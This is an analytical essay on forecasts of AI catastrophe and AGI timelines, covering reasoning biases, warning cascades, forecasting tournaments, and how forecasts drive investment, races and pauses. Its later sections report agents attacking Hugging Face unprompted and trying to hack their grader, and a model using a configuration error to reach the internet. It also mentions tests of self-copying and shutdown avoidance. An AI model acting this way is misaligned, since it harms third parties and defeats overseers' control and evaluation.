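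The bare claim that AI will kill everyone by 2035 sounds absurd to many people. It sounds more plausible as a detailed story with a cause and a motive, in which companies skip safety tests because they are racing each other, and the AIs then act to prevent anyone from switching them off. But the longer story can't be more likely than the bare claim it includes.

The Istanbul result can be read more charitably. Nobody gave both estimates, so nobody contradicted themselves. People who read about Poland may have seen a route to a suspension that the others overlooked. If so, the higher estimate may have been the better one, and the people who said 0.14% failed to imagine that route, which is a mistake a good scenario can correct.

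Some people still commit the fallacy when they see both statements together. When 115 students were asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Students made this mistake much less often when they estimated numbers of people instead of percentages. Of those who estimated what percentage of men fitted each description, 65% gave the higher figure to the narrower one, compared with 25% of those who estimated how many of 100 men fitted each, and 11% of those who also estimated first how many were over 55. Readers of an AI scenario could try something similar by imagining 100 possible futures and counting how many are left after each event in the story.

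Readers may also mistake a scenario for a forecast. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes both AI 2027 and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That overstates AI 2027, which describes a deliberately fast case. But a writer telling a story has to choose one sequence of events and can't attach a probability to every sentence. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky warned futurists against unnecessary detail and asked how anyone writing about a future arms race could know that China would be in it. He can consistently expect a catastrophe and distrust detailed stories about it if he thinks many different sequences of events would lead to one.

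### Ten steps at 80% each

Sceptics often treat the case for catastrophe as a chain and ask how likely each link is. El Louadi, for instance, examines in turn the claims that AI will rapidly improve itself, that this will produce superintelligence, and that the superintelligence will have lethal goals. If a story needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole story has a chance of

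0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%, even though every step is likely.

However, the steps may not be independent. Someone estimating the probability of the seventh step should assume that the first six have happened. For example, a company that has failed to notice its AI deceiving it is probably also more likely to miss what the AI does next. When ten events each have an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen can be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how they are related.

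Different stories can also end in the same catastrophe, and their chances then add up. The table compares some simple cases:

| Assumptions | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One story, ten independent steps at 80% | 11% |
| One story, first step at 80%, each later step at 97% once the earlier ones have happened | 61% |
| Five independent stories, each with ten independent steps at 80% | 43% |
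| The same five stories, but with their first five steps in common | 28% |

The results are very sensitive to the guesses. In the first case, raising the probability of each step from 80% to 90% more than triples the total, to 35%, while lowering it to 70% cuts the total to under 3%.

Optimists can make the same mistake with multiplication in reverse. If humanity's survival depends on ten independent safeguards all working, and each has an 80% chance of working, then survival has an 11% chance. Multiplication can make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely, depending on which one is thought to need many things to happen. Tversky and Kahneman point out that thinking in scenarios favours the success of a careful plan, which is a sequence of likely steps, over its failure, which could happen in many individually unlikely ways. If an AI catastrophe would be the failure of a plan to keep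 AI safe, people who think in scenarios may well underestimate its likelihood.

### How warnings spread and what they do to readers

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1999 article, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein combined this habit with the information cascade to describe what they called an availability cascade. Repeating a claim about a danger makes it easier to recall and so more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. Some repeat it because they assume others know something they don't. Others doubt it privately but go along or keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Activists, journalists and companies can start a cascade on purpose. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was the alarm in the late 1970s over toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, which they thought went beyond the evidence.

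Warnings about AI could easily spread in this way. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Reading thirty articles about that one statement makes extinction come to mind much more easily. The claim a cascade spreads may be true, and a cascade can spread reassurance as well as alarm. If people who worry about AI expect ridicule, they may stay silent, and others will take their silence as agreement that there is nothing to worry about.

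Frightening claims also tend to attract more attention than other claims, often for good reason. Suppose that ignoring a predator does an animal 1,000 times as much harm as running from a rustle in the grass. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above one in 1,000, so a sensible animal will run from many harmless rustles. It is a mistake to infer from the urge to run that a predator is probably there.

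*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. Someone can be only one-sixth confident that a star *will* come up, but a star *could* come up on four of the six faces. An expert who says that AI could wipe out humanity may be making a claim about what could happen, while the audience remembers a claim about what will happen.

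Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, measured how warnings affect readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

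Warnings of existential catastrophe from AI raised people's ratings of its capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6–7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The capability question was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm.

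People in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The warnings didn't consistently distract them from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the warnings rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Reading five headlines seems to change opinions slightly. Opinions might change much more among people who read such warnings for years and whose friends read them too, but a short experiment can't measure that.

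### Comparisons with religion

The best-known comparison between AI and religious prophecy is in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the religion scholar Robert Geraci. He compared popular writing by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. In both he found dissatisfaction with the present world, the expectation of a perfect new one, and the hope of living there in a better body. For Moravec and Kurzweil, living in a better body meant copying human minds into machines. Geraci wrote mainly about hopes of salvation, so his comparison applies at least as well to AI enthusiasts as to people who fear extinction.

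The warnings share other features with religious prophecy. Melton observes in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* that groups awaiting the end of an age typically see themselves as key figures at a turning point in history. People who work on AI safety could easily come to see themselves this way, which might make them reluctant to conclude that the danger is small. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) quotes critics in the *Washington Post* who said that claims about AI's existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research".

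A forecast can resemble a religious prophecy and still be right. People described nuclear war in apocalyptic language too, even though the weapons were real. Followers of a prophet usually rely on revelation, while many AI forecasters rely on measurements and publish arguments that others can challenge. The long record of failed prophecies is good evidence against using revelation to date the end of the world, but much weaker evidence about forecasts made by other methods. Any record of human extinction predictions would also contain only failures, because nobody would survive to record a success.

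The comparison to religion is more useful as a reason to check how a group treats doubt. Members of a group that ridicules critics or rewards increasingly alarming forecasts will tend to agree with each other regardless of the evidence. An outsider can look for those habits without deciding whether the group counts as religious.

### What happens when the date passes

Many people's ideas about how believers react when a predicted catastrophe fails to arrive come from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. Martin believed that aliens had warned her of a flood that would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

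Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, Martin announced that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light, and followers who had made little effort to recruit anyone began to seek publicity. The book concludes that committed believers who support one another may respond to a failed prophecy by believing more firmly and looking for converts. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people try to reduce the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

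Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, using newly unsealed archives, that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. Its members had sent out announcements, published Martin's messages in magazines and planned a book. In April 1954, Martin had reported that an alien told her to find followers. According to Kelly, she recanted after the prophecy failed, and the group broke up.

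Kelly also found that the researchers had influenced the events they were there to observe. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prediction failed, Riecken told a leading member, Charles Laughead, that he was struggling with his faith, and Laughead replied with a passionate speech about having given up too much to doubt. Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up and wrote the message saying the flood had been called off.

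The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news report on the paper, notes that not everyone thinks the paper overturns the book's whole argument. Other evidence is mixed. Melton claimed in 1985 that failed dates tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly replies that of the five groups Melton cited as survivors, two fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. He suspects scholars overestimate survival because groups that have dissolved are harder to study. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates reduced the group's efforts to win converts, but the movement survived.

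AI forecasters who give probabilities are in a different position from Martin. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2035. If 2027 ends without AGI, she should rule out the futures in which it had already arrived. Of the remaining 80 percentage points, 40 fall between the start of 2028 and the end of 2035, so her probability of AGI by the end of 2035 should drop to 50%. Her continued belief follows from her original forecast, though a critic who remembers Festinger's book might take it for stubbornness. If she had given AGI a 95% chance by the end of 2027, its failure to arrive should also make her doubt the method behind her forecast.

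### Why safety is easy to believe in

The idea of extinction may attract people less than critics of the warnings suppose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action on AI because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and see no connection to their own lives. The paper, which includes a test of messages on 1,063 people, reports that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of its four authors work for a foundation that campaigns on AI, so they have an interest in finding messages that work. Their result does, however, fit Hoes and Gilardi's finding that immediate harms worry people more.

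METR's time horizon illustrates the difficulty with exponential growth. Suppose AI can complete one-hour tasks today and two-hour tasks in four months. Someone who expects another hour to be added every four months will predict ten-hour tasks three years from now. If the horizon instead doubles every four months, it will reach 512 hours. The slower forecast can be right, because growth can level off, but people who assume linear growth without noticing will be badly surprised if the doubling continues. The superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may have made this kind of mistake.

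A good safety record can be reassuring for bad reasons. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. According to Price, NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100 launches. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

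0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

so the record was almost as likely on their figure as on the managers'. The years that humanity has spent with weaker AI are worse evidence still, because a system that could overpower people would be a different machine from the ones with the good record.

People who benefit from a project going ahead also have reasons to reject warnings about it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its booster rockets, argued that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected angrily. AI companies and their investors have far more money at stake than Thiokol had. But people can also profit from alarm. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens arguments for regulation.

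Price wrote his article largely in reply to that editorial, which had called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be for people to take it seriously. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a rough upper limit for a risk to the whole species. Someone therefore needs only a modest case to persuade others to investigate the risk from AI, but would need extraordinary confidence to dismiss it.

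This rule can seem to justify too much. If a tiny chance of an enormous disaster always deserves attention, anyone can demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Price answers that we have to rely on experts to separate serious warnings from invented ones, and that the chances claimed for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That answer works only if the experts' estimates are informative, so the earlier worry about biased experts applies here too. His rule is also a test of which risks deserve investigation, not of which disasters are likely, but people who adopt it may come to believe in a catastrophe simply because they spend so much time thinking about it.

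### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find out why its 2022 persuasion tournament had ended without consensus. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or its risks. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks they read, forecast and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

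The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives each group's median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The two groups' odds changed by similar proportions, although the concerned group appears to have moved much further. The sceptics' odds rose by about a fifth, and the concerned group's fell by a quarter. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their changes. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap.

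Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed mainly about what would come next. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. The groups also differed over how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery.

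The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics preferred to wait for demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. One reader commented, though, that the concerned group's summary of its own position began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, which would mean that the sceptics are the ones relying on a long series of conditions.

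Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. This is not very surprising, because if both sides agreed on how likely each answer was and what it would mean, they would have little left to disagree about.

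Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Deferring to peers may be sensible, but it also means that each group could keep its view because its members were all waiting for one another to change theirs.

In another comment, a reader argued that the failure to persuade good forecasters should count heavily against the concerned group. He thought its members had more to lose by changing their minds, since they might be among the most important people in history if they were right. His point about motives is fair, but the organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the project is weak evidence of how open-minded readers would react. Even the sceptics' final figure of 0.12% is about 12,000 times Price's limit of one in ten million, and many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high.

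### Planning for early dates and believing in them

People who worry about catastrophe often prepare for AGI to arrive early, even if they think it will probably come late. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years and thinks her work would do five times as much good if it does, because few people would have had time to prepare. An hour spent preparing for early AGI then has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for later AGI, so she should prepare for early AGI even though she thinks it is unlikely.

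Her colleagues see only what she works on, and they may conclude that she expects AGI within five years. If they defer to her, they will adopt a forecast she never made. She may also come to expect early AGI herself, because after months of planning for it she can picture it in detail, and what is easy to picture seems likely. If her 20% drifts up to 50%, she will count the importance of early AGI twice, once in her probability and again in the factor of five. An hour on early AGI was 1.25 times as valuable as an hour on later AGI under her original beliefs, but it will now seem five times as valuable.

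Planning over a wide range of dates helps guard against this. Training researchers, building an organisation or writing a book may take five years to produce results. On her original figures, such a project has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so its expected value is 80% of what it would be if AGI were certain to come later. That loss is modest if the project could achieve several times as much as a quicker one. Governments, leading companies and technology may also have changed by 2035, so a plan for that year shouldn't depend too closely on the politics of 2026.

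There is still a serious case for concentrating on early dates. Work designed for early AGI often remains useful if AGI comes late, while a project that needs ten years is of little use if AGI arrives in three. Early AGI is also easier to plan for because the world would still resemble the present one. A third approach is to look for actions that make sense for almost any arrival date, so that a small change in the median forecast doesn't require a new plan.

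Whichever approach people take, they can avoid misleading others by giving the probability and the plan separately. A listener learns much more from "I'm preparing for AGI by 2031, which I think has a 20% chance" than from "my timeline is 2031".

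## Forecasts that speed up or delay AI: investment, races and pauses

People who prepare for early AGI may change when it arrives. Investors who expect it by 2031 might pay for more data centres, which could make it arrive sooner. A government with the same forecast might restrict the largest training runs, which could delay it.

### The bank that failed because people expected it to

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in a way that makes it true. A prediction about Halley's comet can't do this, because it doesn't affect the comet's orbit. In Merton's imagined example, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that the Last National Bank, which is sound, can't repay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm more depositors, and the bank fails because no bank can repay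 everyone at once. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right.

Merton also described two countries that each believe war is inevitable. Each responds to the other's preparations by preparing more, and so the expectation helps to cause the war. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it does not come true.

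Belief has limits, even in banking. Before the United States had deposit insurance, runs usually brought down only banks that were already weak. Money and talent can likewise bring a feasible invention forward, but they can't make an unworkable method work. (A forecast can also seem to come true through a loose definition, or influence AI models trained on it, but those are separate effects.)

### A believed wait and an actual wait

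Suppose early dates attract investment, so that the wait for AGI depends partly on how long people think it will be. If they believe the wait is T years, let the actual wait be

8 + 0.5T

If people believe AGI is 16 years away, it arrives in 16 years, and this is the only forecast that comes true. If they believe it is ten years away, it arrives in 13, which is three years sooner than if they had believed 16 but three years later than they expected. The ten-year forecast speeds up AGI but doesn't come true, so it doesn't meet Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

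Now suppose early dates provoke caution instead, and the actual wait is

18 − 0.5T

If people believe transformative AI is four years away, it then takes 16 years to arrive. The forecaster seems to have underestimated the wait by 12 years, although it was that long partly because people believed her. If people believe it is 16 years away, everyone relaxes and it arrives in ten. Only a forecast of 12 years comes true when people believe it.

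| Believed wait | Actual wait if early dates attract investment | Actual wait if early dates provoke caution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 16 | 16 | 10 |
| 24 | 20 | 6 |

Both effects probably operate at once. If they were equally strong, the average of the two formulas would be a 13-year wait, whatever people believed. A historian would then find no link between forecasts and the arrival date, even though each effect was large.

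Forecasters could also account for their own influence. If they see that a belief in ten years leads to a wait of 13, they might announce 13, but under the investment formula that leads to a wait of 14.5, and announcing 14.5 leads to 15.25. Each revision halves the distance to 16, because a one-year change in belief changes the actual wait by only half a year. If it changed the wait by a year and a half, as in the formula 1.5T − 8, a belief in 16 years would still prove correct, but starting from 14, successive revisions would give 13, 11.5 and 9.25. An investment boom or an arms race might behave like this for a while, with each earlier forecast attracting enough money to justify a still earlier one.

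*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict, which it calls performative. A prediction is stable if it is right about the outcomes that follow when people act on it, and under certain conditions, repeatedly retraining a model on new data leads to a stable prediction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) adds that retraining can settle down even when the model's influence is strong, as long as the data contain a pattern that the model doesn't affect. But AGI arrives at most once, so its forecasters can't retrain on a series of outcomes. They have to work out their own influence in advance, and nobody has measured it.

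### Moore's law as a timetable

Forecasts about computer chips offer a historical comparison. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and he predicted that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to about two years. The trend continued for decades, and Mollick (2006) describes Moore's law as the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy in both academic and popular writing. On this account, companies adopted the law's predictions as production goals, and meeting those goals made the law look reliable.

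A shared forecast is especially useful in chipmaking because each new generation needs new machines and materials from many firms at once. Suppose three suppliers could each be ready in two years, but none gains anything by being ready before the others. If they all expect the next generation in three years, it will take three years. The same is true of any date at least two years away, so a published timetable can determine when the next generation arrives by setting the date they all expect.

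In the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry began publishing such a timetable, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, and an international version followed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress because the leading companies agreed to keep it going to help them coordinate. Moore came to a similar view. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that the law had almost driven the industry rather than just recorded its progress.

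The economist Dale Jorgenson found that the interval between chip generations shortened from three years to two in 1995, soon after the first roadmap. He attributed this to stronger competition, which could explain the change without the roadmap. But the roadmap may have added to the competition by showing every company what pace it had to beat.

But the trend was already more than 25 years old when the roadmap appeared. Companies may have used Moore's forecast informally before then, but Mollick says foreign competition was critical to the law's early pace and thinks the law's reputation is hard to reconcile with its actual performance. Moore also changed his forecast's doubling time from one year to two, which shows the forecast following the industry. Kevin Kelly, who named the Maes-Garreau law, goes further and argues that the trend comes from the materials themselves, so people could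 do little to speed it up.

The roadmaps' failures are probably the best evidence that their forecasts were not purely self-fulfilling. The roadmaps set targets for processor speed as well as component size, but chips were becoming too hot to keep getting faster, and the 2007 edition cut its speed projections drastically. The same companies had coordinated around both sets of targets. Shared belief therefore probably helped the industry move together, but only as fast as physics allowed.

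AI companies have no joint roadmap and keep many of their plans secret, but their suppliers must decide years ahead how many chips, power stations and buildings AI will need. A widely believed forecast could coordinate those suppliers much as a joint roadmap would.

### Whether AGI dates moved the money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. They planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count after their first-quarter results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the planned total at $720–740 billion at the end of October. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024.

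Belief in early AGI could explain this, but so could demand from paying customers. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that in the third quarter Google's cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion, and that Google cannot meet demand for its data centres. A company in that position would build more even if its managers thought AGI was a century away. The two explanations overlap, though, because some of the biggest cloud customers are AI companies funded partly by investors hoping for AGI.

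The timing gives some evidence about whether forecasts or revenue drive investment. During 2025, most of the well-known forecasters who revised their AGI dates moved them later. If those dates had been driving investment, it should have slowed, but the four companies spent about 64% more than in 2024. In early 2026, forecasters moved their dates earlier and the companies raised their plans, but revenue was also growing quickly, so only 2025 helps distinguish the two explanations, and it favours revenue. This is a rough test, because companies commit to data centres well in advance and their managers may ignore published forecasts. The plans announced in early 2027 will be the first since forecasters sharply shortened their timelines in November.

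The most direct evidence that dates matter comes from Meta, which plans to spend $135–145 billion and has no large cloud business to explain it. In September 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the *Access* podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. He explicitly tied spending to a date, giving the example of a company that builds for superintelligence in five years when it turns out to be possible in three. But AI also improves Meta's advertising, and an executive defending a large budget has reason to make the stakes sound high, so his statement doesn't establish how much of the spending depends on the date.

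Companies that train the most advanced models spend further ahead of their income. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a news report in Hungary's Világgazdaság, says OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than its revenue of $35 billion this year. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which 27% went on serving paying users and the rest on training, research, free users and other things. Some of this spending makes sense only if much better models are coming, but those models needn't be AGI. A company that expects its rival to release a better product next year has to train one too.

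A company that is confident AGI will come soon may still buy less computing than its forecast would justify, because an error of one year, which is small for an AGI forecast, could bankrupt it. An episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast discussed whether Anthropic was investing too little in computing, given Dario Amodei's short timelines. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year, expects to earn $300 billion next year, and signs contracts that will cost it $250 billion. If the growth comes a year late, it will owe $250 billion and have only $100 billion to pay with.

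Expectations of powerful AI probably mattered more when they led people to start companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says his beliefs about AI's benefits and dangers eventually led to the founding of Anthropic. The company was meant to make the whole industry safer by example. He says its example is stronger when it leads, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. People worried about AI thus added a strong competitor to the race, but the size of the effect is unknown because another company might have taken Anthropic's place.

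More money may also change the date less than one would expect. Effective computation, which takes better algorithms into account, has grown about 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a single permanent doubling of spending brings any given amount of effective computation forward by

ln 2 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.29 years

or about three and a half months. If belief in AGI had doubled the industry's budgets, it would have hastened AGI by only that much on this calculation. The effect would be larger if spending keeps growing only while investors keep believing, because a loss of faith would then slow progress every year.

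That may become more important, since the companies are starting to need outside money. Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an Italian news report, cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027 and fall $163 billion short. Four technology giants lost $900 billion in market value after their October results, though Google's fall also reflected slower growth in its search business. Shareholders confident that AGI was two years away would probably have been less alarmed by the spending.

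### What interest rates say about expectations

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, whether it went well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have almost none. Either expectation should make savings scarcer and push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. A simplified version of the standard formula is

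r = ρ + γg + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their spending, γ is how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, g = 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%. If they expected ordinary growth but a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8%. When the three economists first made the argument, long-term real rates in the US were below 2%.

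Low rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but weaker evidence that they dismiss it. Suppose growth will stay at 2% for ten years and then jump to 30%. On the same assumptions, these are the rates that a 30-year bond should pay, depending on how likely investors think the jump is:

| Chance of the jump | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
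| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

The interest rate rises slowly at first because a bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which its owner is still relatively poor, since that is when the bond is worth most to her. Investors could therefore assign the jump a 10% chance with little effect on the market.

Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI might also save more, which would push interest rates down. And the people who expect AGI soonest may not have enough money to move the bond market.

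Világgazdaság reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds has stayed high, but this isn't a clear sign that investors have changed their minds about AI. Bond yields also reflect expected inflation, and heavy borrowing by AI companies can raise rates whatever lenders believe about AGI. AI-related debt issuance passed $500 billion in 2026.

### From an essay to a call for a national programme

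A forecast can also influence governments, especially if it seems to describe a race. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. He argued that AGI would give its owners a decisive military advantage, that China would try to steal or match American work, and that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared that effort to the Manhattan Project.

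Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to and acquire AGI. The resemblance to the essay suggests that it, or the discussion around it, may have influenced the commission. But the commission had been warning about Chinese technology for two decades, the US had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for any large government research project.

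The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission gave almost no evidence that China was racing to AGI. A false belief about a rival can become true, as in Merton's example of the two countries. Suppose each country would take 12 years to build AGI at its own pace, but would hurry to finish in eight if it thought the other was racing. Whether both expect a race or neither does, their expectations prove correct. One mistaken report that a rival is racing could therefore start a race and look accurate afterwards.

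The federal project closest to what the commission wanted was probably the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compared the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose was to use AI and government laboratories for scientific research, not to build AGI first. By autumn 2026 the White House had also obtained a voluntary safety accord from leading AI companies and agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline but wants the US to keep its export controls.

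The essay had a clearer effect on Aschenbrenner's own business. He started an investment fund based on its ideas, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the fund had more than $1.5 billion. Its investors were evidently backing a view of when AGI will come. A fund that buys existing shares can push up their price and so make it slightly cheaper for AI companies to raise money, though it doesn't build any data centres itself.

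### The calls to slow down in 2026

People can use a forecast of an early date to argue for more caution as easily as for more investment. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but the leading companies carried on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thought a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be very useful with today's models.

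Warnings can also backfire. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) says the belief that doom is inevitable is false and self-fulfilling, presumably because people who think nothing can help won't try to prevent it. He also thinks sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable. If so, an alarming forecast may increase caution at first but reduce it later, an effect the simple formula for caution leaves out.

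By August 2026 the industry's mood had changed. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared AI development to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, although the AI companies had no formal agreement. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis had proposed an industry body to test them. Siegler also mentioned the idea of "pacing the frontier", which is the title of a 2026 open letter. Amodei took up the phrase in September.

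Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of AI and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

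His two reasons are connected. The attack did little damage, and he worried mostly about what a similar swarm might do in six to 12 months, when he thought it could take over much of the internet. The attack showed that AI could misbehave in this way, but it would have been a much weaker argument for slowing down if he had expected AI to stay at its July level for 20 years.

### Pauses with and without an incident

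The companies' main steps that autumn had different stated reasons:

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model, from November to January | Better security and alignment were needed first |
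| 30 November | OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people | People might lose control of much more intelligent systems |

OpenAI paused training in September because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems and fixed the flaws they found. It would have needed to do this regardless of when it expected AGI.

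Anthropic's delay is the clearest example of a company slowing down because of what it expected. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay would last at least six weeks and was not a reaction to any incident. The company wanted to improve the alignment of its next model and protect it from theft. It was responding to a forecast of that model's abilities, though not necessarily to a forecast of when AGI would arrive. But the July attack and less severe incidents at Anthropic had also shown how AI systems could fail, so the decision wasn't entirely independent of them.

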